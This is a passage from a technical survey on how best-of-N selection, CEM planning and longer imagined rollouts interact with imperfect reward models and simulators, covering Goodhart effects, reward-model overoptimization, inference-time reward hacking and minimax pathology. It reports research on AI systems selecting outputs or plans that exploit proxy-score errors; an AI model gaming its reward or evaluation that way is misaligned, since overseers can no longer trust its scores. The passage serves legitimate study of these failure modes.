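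Because the formula for n* contains an exponential, its value is very sensitive to the two distributions. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to MATH problems, the average means and variances in the paper give an n* of about 4 with the reward model RAMO and about 25,000 with the Skywork model. These figures are rough because each problem has its own distributions and the normal shape is only an approximation. For MATH answers by another language model, Pythia-12B, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 47% of the sets of correct answers that RAMO scored, while a skewed, heavier-tailed family passed for 81%.

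A planner choosing among candidates doesn't know which ones are good, so the stopping rule that Yano and colleagues propose uses only the scores. After at least 32 candidates, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution has the larger spread and the number of candidates has reached the estimated n*.

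With a planned N of 8,192, this saved 28% of the samples for the Skywork model and barely changed overall accuracy. On the reward-hacking subset, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%. With another reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it saved 32% of the samples and raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6% on that subset and from 34.3% to 35.0% overall.

The rule stops too early if wrong answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread, because more sampling would then help. If the rule also requires the two means to differ by at least 1, these cases fall from 1.4% to 0.4%, but the rule covers only 57% of cases instead of 71%. Very rare errors are harder for a planner to handle. If one candidate in 1,000 gets a false score, a batch of 32 contains such a candidate only about 3% of the time, and the fit can't detect a group that isn't in the sample.

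### Heavy-tailed errors

Plans are often better or worse by degrees instead of correct or incorrect. A candidate's score can then be modelled as its true value plus an error, as in the normal model, but with a heavy-tailed error. A normal error that exceeds 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of also exceeding 5. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³, an error that exceeds 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5. A very high score therefore almost always comes from one huge error when only the error is heavy-tailed, whereas it usually combines a high true value with a positive error when both are normal.

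Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches that of a random candidate as the threshold rises without limit. The winning score in best-of-N selection also rises without limit as N grows, if scores have no upper bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post in which this work first appeared, plots an example where the true value first improves with selection and then loses the whole gain.

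If true value has no upper bound and the error is independent with a tail thinner than any exponential, as a normal error has, the average true value instead grows without limit. A limit on the possible scores also rules out the heavy-tailed result, but it doesn't make the top scores accurate, because many bad candidates may tie at the maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* mainly studies the training of language models on human feedback. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. This penalty gives little protection when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can raise an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand with a divergence of only about 0.013, and if that output's score is high enough, this can raise the average score by any amount. Best-of-N can multiply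 an output's probability by at most N, so it would need about a million candidates to make the same output that likely. The paper proves that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

### Objections to the independence assumption

The result about selection above a threshold requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably violate it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Another reader objects to the word "catastrophic" because the search only ends up where it started, no better than a random choice. The authors reply that they meant an analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill completely, and that independent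 errors can't push the average below its starting point.

Selection can lower the expected true value when a candidate's error depends on its true value. If the two are jointly normal, with a the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, each extra point of score changes the expected true value by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that selection keeps improving the true value when a is larger than b, whatever the covariance. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by 0.25. This could happen if a simulator strongly overrates bad plans and underrates good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly for candidates of low value, and selection pushes the true value to its minimum.

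Selection can also fail with light-tailed errors if their size depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all others get exact scores. The scores are unbiased at every true value, yet the average true value of the selected candidates goes to zero as the score threshold for selection rises. This happens because a score of 6 is far more likely to belong to a mediocre candidate with a large error than to a candidate actually worth 6. If the best candidates had the same errors as the mediocre ones, selection would keep improving the true value. A simulator that predicts excellent plans perfectly and ordinary ones badly can therefore be worse at very high thresholds than one that predicts both badly.

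There is little evidence that today's reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a language model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. A sample of this size would usually miss an error that affects one output in 100,000, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, and found only small gains. Earlier experiments had nonetheless found that quality declines when developers optimize hard against a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because error and true value are statistically dependent, not because the errors are heavy-tailed.

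### Why CEM breaks these formulas

In best-of-N, p is the same for every candidate, but CEM changes the distribution it samples from after each round, so p can change too. Setting N = 9,000 in 1 − (1 − p)^N for the planner of Tian and colleagues would treat all its candidates as draws from the first distribution.

Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, and the simulator gives higher scores the further a plan moves in one direction, for example towards larger motor commands. In reality, plans that go more than 4 standard deviations in that direction fail. The first round produces such a plan once in about 32,000 draws. CEM then moves the mean to that of the top-scoring tenth, which lies 1.76 standard deviations out, while the spread of each number barely shrinks. If the simulator's scores keep rising in that direction, p changes as follows, ignoring sampling noise:

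| Round | Mean of the distribution | p (plans beyond 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 89% |

Four rounds use 1,200 candidates. If the planner drew all of them from the first distribution, the chance of at least one plan beyond 4 would be 3.7%. The factor-N bound holds within each round for that round's own p. It doesn't limit how often the whole search ends on a plan beyond 4, because the overrated plans of one round set the starting point of the next, even if none of them has failed yet.

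An isolated false score is less dangerous to CEM than to best-of-N. Suppose a search over one number has most of its elites clustered around a good value and a fraction f clustered around a distant, overrated one. The new distribution puts the overrated cluster √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from its mean. With one false elite out of 30, this distance is 5.4, so the next round almost never samples there. With six out of 30, it is 2.0, and about seven of the next 300 candidates land at or beyond the false cluster. If all of those get false scores, they become elites, and the search converges on the false cluster within about five rounds. With five false elites instead of six, the false cluster disappears. For p = 0.001, best-of-300 picks an erroneous winner 26% of the time, whereas this search would nearly always discard the error.

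The formulas also assume that the planner finds and executes the top scorer. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) compared 900 of the 9,000 candidates from each CEM search with a solution already known to work. In 17 of 20 failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900, so CEM had settled in a region that was worse by the simulator's own scoring. CEM also executes the mean of the final elites without scoring it. If the elites form two clusters, the mean can fall between them, where neither cluster's scores apply.

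For a search like this, the formulas can predict how likely the first round is to contain a false score, but not where the search ends, because that depends on how the simulator's errors are arranged across neighbouring plans. The formulas apply again if the planner runs several independent CEM searches and executes the final plan with the best predicted score, with p as the fraction of searches that end in a plan with a false score and N as the number of searches. If 10% of searches end that way and false scores always win, the winner of five searches has a false score 41% of the time.

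## What best-of-N experiments with learned reward models show about N and accuracy

Measuring how the best N depends on a scorer's accuracy requires thousands of candidates per decision, each with a known true value. These are easier to collect with language models than with robots. A language model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model picks one, and a more trusted judge evaluates the pick.

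### A gold judge and its imitations

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that later studies build on. Human judgements cost too much for large sweeps of N, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. Its score, the gold reward, counted as the true value. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. For each prompt, a language model wrote N answers, the proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. Gold scores are scaled to a variance of 1, with the average unselected answer at 0. The experiment can't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

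Averaged over many prompts, the winner's gold reward rose with N and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts follow this pattern much less closely. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner at N = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At N = 100 the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At N = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

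### Measuring search by KL divergence

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against how far selection had moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. They measured this distance with the KL divergence. If π₀ is the distribution of unselected answers and π the distribution of winners, then

KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))], averaged over answers y drawn from π

It is zero when selection changes nothing.

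For best-of-N, it can be calculated without looking at a single answer. Take an answer whose score beats a fraction u of the source's answers. If ties never occur, selection makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives for continuous scores. The logarithm of that ratio is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N over the winners. The divergence is therefore

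KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as always exact, is only an upper bound when the source has a finite number of possible outputs. Its counterexample is a source with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and grows without limit as N increases. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is accurate when N²δ is far below 1. A robot policy that samples continuous motor commands normally meets the no-ties condition, but a web agent choosing among five buttons does not.

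### From a fitted curve to a value of N

With d for the square root of the divergence, the average gold reward of the winner closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000. It also predicted the results well when they later tested N up to 60,000.

The first term follows from the normal model described earlier. The expected maximum m of N standard normal draws is about 1.3 times d for every N from 3 to 1,000, so the winner's average value, m × ρ × t, is about 1.3ρt × d. With normal, independent errors there would be no second term, and gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so past the point where length helps.

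The gold reward peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its height there is α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, where the gold reward is 0.8 and the KL divergence is 4. Solving ln N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 147. For large N, e^(KL + 1) approximates N well, and it gives 148 here.

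| N | KL | d | Gold reward with α = 0.8, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Choosing N = 1,000 instead of 147 loses about 5% of the achievable gain, and N = 10 still achieves 83% of it. These figures are averages, though, and some individual selections are disastrous. The proxy score also keeps rising with N, so the winner's score becomes less believable even where its true value barely changes.

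The flatness also makes the best N hard to estimate. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak by a third, to 1.07, and moves it from N = 147 to about N = 3,300. Raising β to 0.25 moves it to N = 34.

### What a more accurate proxy changed

α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies reached better gold rewards overall and had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues read as a gradual gain in robustness.

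Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve the gold reward, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it a lot. The results also weakly supported the idea that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data.

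Using a larger language model to write the answers did not help in the same way. Answers from a model with 6 billion parameters started out better than those from a model with 1.2 billion, but they gained less from selection. The gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. If planners behave the same way, a better robot policy would improve the candidates without making the winner's score more trustworthy.

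### More comparisons, higher peaks

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they recorded the peak gain, which is the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192, measured relative to an unselected answer.

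The peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and a statistical test didn't distinguish between the two. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, the curve in √(ln M) predicted better than the one in ln M.

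According to both curves, more data keeps raising the peak, but slowly. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 adds 0.37 but takes ten times as many new comparisons.

In the noiseless runs, the answer with the higher gold reward always won the comparison. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random, with better answers more likely to win, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still fitted, though slightly less closely, and explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

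For the N at which the peak falls, their main guide is a theorem. Let σ be the standard deviation of true values, K the divergence, and p the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. No way of using M comparisons can then achieve an average gain above

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This ceiling stops rising once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the N at which this happens grows in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case where the gain provably keeps growing until K reaches ln(p√(2M)). In that case, the useful N grows with the square root of M. Ten times as many comparisons should therefore support between three and ten times as many candidates.

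That range is less certain than the result about height, because the statistical fits tested the peak's height, not its location. The theorem also explains why gains stop but not why they reverse, because each proxy score in its construction equals the expected true value given the data. Selecting harder on such a score can't lower the average true value.

The theory assumes that true values are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards for four prompts and found all of them skewed to the left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has 0). The worst answers are further from the average than the best ones, so there are usually fewer outstanding answers to find with a large N than under a normal distribution. The check used only gold rewards, so it didn't test whether the proxies' errors have heavy tails.

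### How often the curve turns down

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible curve shapes, only two of which end in a decline. Yano and colleagues obtained the same four shapes by comparing tails.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports some of the clearest declines in accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from three tests, and the OASST reward model selected among its answers.

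| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with two small reward models from the newer Skywork series also rose and then fell as N increased, and these models did worse than OASST. Yu and colleagues wanted to test a remedy, so they chose a setting where the problem was obvious.

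In other searches, accuracy declined little or not at all. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model to select among generated images. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at N = 32. On hard prompts, it rose until about N = 120 and then stayed flat up to 128. Accuracy peaked earlier only on prompts about new objects, at N = 20, and was just 0.6 points lower by N = 32.

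Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest check in *Whether or Where?*, testing 13 reward models on five tasks with N up to 32. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than an average answer. All six were on a programming test, MBPP+. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, which used Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. In three other combinations, selection at any N did worse than picking an answer at random. Accuracy fell 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of those three reward models, so a large reward model can evidently be a bad one for a particular task.

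Little can be inferred about N = 512 from results at N = 32. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at quantile u of the source's scores. The average true value of the best-of-N winner is then ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, which can decline as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, usually near the top. At N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to the top 0.1% can change the average by at most 3.2% of the range of true values at N = 32, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest N tested.

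Another experiment varied accuracy while keeping the candidates fixed. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Two reward models scored these answers with the question intact, removed, masked and shuffled. Rank accuracy measures how reliably the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | N at peak | Fall by N = 256 (points) |
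|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (may be chance) |
| Tulu-3 8B | question masked | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (may be chance) |
| Tulu-3 8B | question shuffled | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (may be chance) |
| Tulu-3 8B | answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | question and answer | 81.2% | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | answer only | 79.9% | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | question masked | 79.2% | 256 | none |
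| Skywork Qwen3-4B | question shuffled | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 (may be chance) |

When scoring is less accurate, the peak mostly comes at a smaller N, as expected from the fitted curves. Only one decline is clearly more than chance, and its cause is uncertain because removing the question also changed the chat format in which Tulu-3 received the answer. When the question was masked but the format was kept, the decline nearly vanished.

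In the 65 combinations, ordinary rank accuracy was a good indicator of when a lower N would help, almost as good as a statistic computed only from the top scores. It can still mislead. Gui and colleagues built an artificial example with 82.8% rank accuracy in which selection eventually did worse than a random choice.

### From judging texts to predicting outcomes

A reward model scores the finished text that the user will receive, so its errors are all errors in judging that text. A planner that uses a simulator must predict what each action will lead to, so the action it selects may also score highly because of a predicted consequence that never happens.

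In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated this second kind of error. In 60 simulated manipulation tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of a human hand, a robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A physics simulator predicted five control steps for each candidate, and a rule scored the prediction for safety and progress. This simulator was either exact or had one of three errors: it misplaced objects by random amounts (standard deviation 10 cm), made the arm respond too weakly, or made it respond too strongly. The scoring rule was fixed, so any difference in choices came from the predictions.

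| Scoring simulator | N | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| wrong (average of three errors) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The faulty simulators kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in violations. Search still helped overall, but in some groups of tasks it stopped helping at large N. With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups because they showed the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts.

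Rejecting every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not prevent unsafe choices. Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions with misplaced objects, using the first 5 candidates and then all 75. The number of decisions in which the chosen action looked safe but broke a rule rose from 95 to 161. With more candidates, the planner was more likely to choose an action whose danger the simulator had failed to predict.

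A simulator's errors depend on the action. If a simulated arm moves 20% further than the real one, the simulation is accurate for a command to stay still but off by 2 cm for a command that moves the real arm 10 cm. A planner may then choose a command that brings the simulated arm to a cup but leaves the real arm short of it. Reward models also make larger errors on some texts than on others, but picking a text ends the task. An executed action changes the situation from which the next candidates start, and may take the robot somewhere the simulator is less accurate. But the robot can also detect that it has missed the cup and try again.

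The values of α and β don't carry over to planners either, because they are specific to one source of candidates, one scorer and best-of-N search. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model against the proxy with reinforcement learning, both the improvement and the decline needed far more divergence than with best-of-N. They conclude that divergence shouldn't be used to compare search methods. A curve fitted to best-of-N therefore can't predict where CEM should stop.

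Fitting a new curve is harder for a planner than for a language model. A gold model can score all 8,192 answers to a prompt, which gives the result for every smaller N at once. A physical robot can't easily return to the same starting state to try the plans it didn't choose. Khattar and colleagues could score each choice again with the exact simulator because their robot was simulated.

A planner also has to choose the horizon H, which has no equivalent in a reward model. Over five control steps, a wrong prediction can distort only a few later ones.

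## How longer imagined rollouts change the odds

A longer rollout can include consequences that a shorter one leaves out. It also adds steps where the simulator can make errors, and it increases the number of possible plans, which gives a search more chances to find an overrated one.

### Every step is another chance of a false jump

Suppose each simulated step has a chance q of a false jump in the candidate's favour, such as a cup that moves into the gripper by itself, and that these jumps occur independently. N rollouts of H steps contain NH simulated steps, so the chance that at least one candidate contains a false jump is

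1 − (1 − q)^(NH)

With q = 0.0001 this gives:

| N | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 63% | 99.3% |

N and H affect the chance of at least one false jump only through their product, which is the number of simulated steps and a rough measure of the computation used. A planner that goes from 100 candidates of 10 steps to 20 candidates of 50 steps therefore has the same 9.5% chance. If a candidate with a false jump always wins, this is also the chance of an erroneous winner, and p in the earlier one-step formula is about qH.

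Whether a false jump gets a rollout chosen depends partly on how the planner scores rollouts. If only the last imagined state counts, the jump has to persist to the end to affect the choice. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, score each candidate by its imagined state closest to the goal, so a single false state anywhere in the rollout can decide the choice.

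The formula also assumes that q stays constant, but q may rise because later steps start from predicted states, which may look less and less like the training data. If the chance of a false jump is 0.00001 at the first step and grows in proportion to the step number, the chance of at least one false jump is 5.4% among 100 candidates of 10 steps and 72% among 100 candidates of 50 steps. As with clustered false scores, the risk is lower than the formula gives if jumps tend to occur together in the same rollout.

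### Errors that average out and errors that build up

Small errors at every step can matter as much as rare large ones. Suppose each step adds an independent normal amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to a candidate's true value. After H steps, the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of √H. If the scoring errors are also independent from step to step, the standard deviation of their total grows with √H too, so the ratio of signal to error stays the same. With an error standard deviation of 0.5 per step, overstatement makes up a fifth of the average winning score at every rollout length.

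Many simulator errors persist, however. Suppose each candidate's predicted position drifts by a constant amount per step, and this amount varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.05. The position is then off by one unit of drift after one step, two units after two steps, and so on. If the score adds up the errors over all steps, the total is the drift times 1 + 2 + … + H, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.05 × H(H + 1)/2. For N = 100, the earlier formulas for normal errors give:

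| H | Spread of true values | Spread of errors | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 64 | 2.0 | 159 |

The error becomes as large as the signal near H = 11, and the winner's true value peaks slightly earlier, at H = 9. With independent errors of 0.5 per step, that value would have kept rising, reaching 15.9 at H = 50. Like other shared errors, a drift common to all candidates would not affect the choice.

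Physical systems can also shrink or magnify an error. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error of size ε. With a = 0.8, the total never exceeds 5ε. A drawer being pushed shut behaves like this, because its frame stops it in the same place even if the push is slightly wrong. With a = 1.2, the total reaches 26ε after ten steps and 187ε after twenty. A bottle close to tipping over might behave like this. The same simulator can therefore be accurate enough for long rollouts on one task but only short ones on another.

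### More steps make more plans

With 5 possible actions per step, there are 3,125 five-step plans and about 9.8 million ten-step plans. One-shot best-of-N still scores only N of them, so the larger number of possible plans does not by itself increase the overstatement. It does make good candidates rarer, so the planner more often has only bad plans to compare. If a task requires one particular action at every step and the source picks actions at random, a batch of 100 draws will contain a correct plan about 3% of the time for five steps and about 0.001% of the time for ten.

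A search that covers every plan has no such shortage, but it also finds the largest errors. With b actions at each of H steps, there are b^H plans, so the limit on the largest normal error goes from s√(2 ln N) to s√(2H ln b). For b = 5, that is 4.0s at H = 5 and 5.7s at H = 10. If s grows in proportion to √H, the limit grows in proportion to H. Plans that begin with the same actions share part of their error, so the actual overstatement is usually below this limit.

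CEM falls somewhere between these cases, since it concentrates on promising plans but doesn't cover every plan. In the experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues, each control step has two actions of four numbers each, so CEM searches over 40 numbers for a five-step plan and 240 for a thirty-step plan.

### A maximum at every level of a tree

Some planners build a tree of imagined states instead of separate rollouts. They estimate the value of each state as the value of its best successor, working backwards from the last states to the present one. If the simulator is deterministic and only the scores of the last states contain errors, this gives the same result as taking a single maximum over all the last states. With five actions and four levels there are 625 last states, and the largest of 625 independent normal errors averages about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean error.

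The overstatement is larger if every level adds new errors. When five successors are equally good, the maximum of their five new errors adds at least 1.16s on average at each level, so four levels add at least 4.7s. This can happen when a learned network's value estimates are used to compute further estimates.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect in Q-learning, a method that learns the value Q of each action in each state. It repeatedly updates its estimates by

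Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If n actions are equally good and the errors in their values are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overestimates the value by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For five actions and ε = 0.05, this is at most 0.033. If every update passes on the previous overestimate and adds its own, the total approaches 3.3 at γ = 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz often saw learned values that were too high by 10 or more in one of their simulations, where the final reward of 1 should have been the highest possible value.

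They also calculated how accurate the estimates must be when the agent earns a reward of 1 only on reaching a goal L steps away. With five actions, they expect learning to fail if the error ε exceeds 0.065 for L = 10, 0.0094 for L = 60 or 0.0056 for L = 100. The permitted error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L. On a long path, one step towards the goal changes the discounted value only slightly, so a small overestimate can make a step away look better. The calculation assumes an unfavourable case in which all actions are about equally good and the values further along the path are already correct.

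Such ties are common when a robot can take many similar routes, and rarer in games where only one or two moves are good. In their test, a simulated robot with five actions had to get around an obstacle. With their best-performing estimator, it failed to learn at a discount factor of 0.98. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning, and notes that it can persist throughout training when updates rely on other imperfect estimates.

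### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Research on board games found that searching deeper can do harm for a different reason. Game programs typically use minimax search, which assumes that the player picks the move with the highest value and the opponent picks the one with the lowest. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves, roughly evaluates each resulting position, and works backwards from those values.

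Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that for an infinite class of games, deeper search makes the decision more and more like a random choice, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game. The proof assumes that evaluation errors are independent between positions. As depth increases, all the available moves become increasingly likely to receive the same value, and the program then has to pick at random. This differs from the earlier examples, where inflated scores caused the damage.

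Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two artificial games with the same board, moves and evaluation. In one, a coin-like random draw set each final position independently. In the other, positions reached through similar moves had similar strengths, as they tend to in chess. With five moves available at each turn and seven turns left, the program chose correctly between a winning and a losing move this often:

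| Search depth | Independent positions | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Up to depth 6, deeper search made results steadily worse in one game and slightly better in the other. At depth 6, the evaluation was exact because only one turn remained.

Nau also reports Judea Pearl's result that, for one class of games, the evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid the decline. Pearl found that the decline disappears if some lines of play end early, because the search then finds positions whose value is certain. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes the same condition as a threshold on how often positions must end the game. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that a more suitable model of the evaluation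 error is enough to remove the decline. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, emphasise how many moves are available and how similar nearby positions are.

A robot planner has no opponent, so its search tree has no minimum at every second level to offset the upward bias of its maxima. *Thinking Too Much* studies the same problem in single-agent pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where deeper search can also lead to worse moves. For planners, then, a deeper tree is most promising when similar states have similar values, when some branches end in clear success or failure, or when predictions are more reliable near the end than along the way.

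### How far a simulator's error can reach

Unlike these examples, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, gives a limit that holds for every planner. It bounds how much a policy's value can differ between a simulator and the world, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Let δ be the simulator's largest error over all states and actions, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world assign to any set of next states. Start both in the same state, follow the same policy, and pair up their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. They reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most 1 for each step after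 they separate. Over H steps, the difference in value is at most

Σ [1 − (1 − δ)^t], summed from t = 0 to H − 1

For small δH, this is about δH(H − 1)/2, which grows quadratically in H, as in the drift example. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.44 out of a possible 10 at H = 10, and 10.5 out of a possible 50 at H = 50.

This limit holds for every policy at once, so it does not depend on N. If each policy's score is its expected value in the simulator, and not the result of a single lucky rollout, even an unlimited search can't select a policy whose score overstates its true value by more than this limit.

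### The safe horizon and its limits

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it puts any two policies in the wrong order, so that π is better than π′ in the simulator but worse in the world. A simulator that underestimates every policy's value by half can still be safe by this definition, because the order of the policies can still be right.

The main result is that avoiding every such reversal is practically impossible when the set of policies is large. Suppose we can adjust a policy's action probabilities continuously. If some small adjustment raises the policy's value in the simulator and lowers it in the world, the simulator ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. The proof shows that such an adjustment always exists unless all policies rank in the same order in the simulator and the world, or all policies have equal value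 in one of them. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

The theorem doesn't cover a planner that compares 100 fixed candidates, because that set is finite. The paper gives an example of three policies that every simulator ranks correctly, but leaves open which finite sets have this property in general. The theorem also counts a reversal of a millionth of a point as exploitation, so it doesn't show whether a planner will fail badly.

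The paper therefore adds a tolerance g. A simulator is g-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than g while the world prefers the other by more than g. For that to happen, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2g, so at least one error must exceed g. The simulation lemma rules this out at short horizons. With discounting, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), and the sharpest form of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, limits the error to h(h − 1)δ/(1 + (h − 1)δ). Setting this equal to g gives the safe horizon:

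h = ½[(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)]

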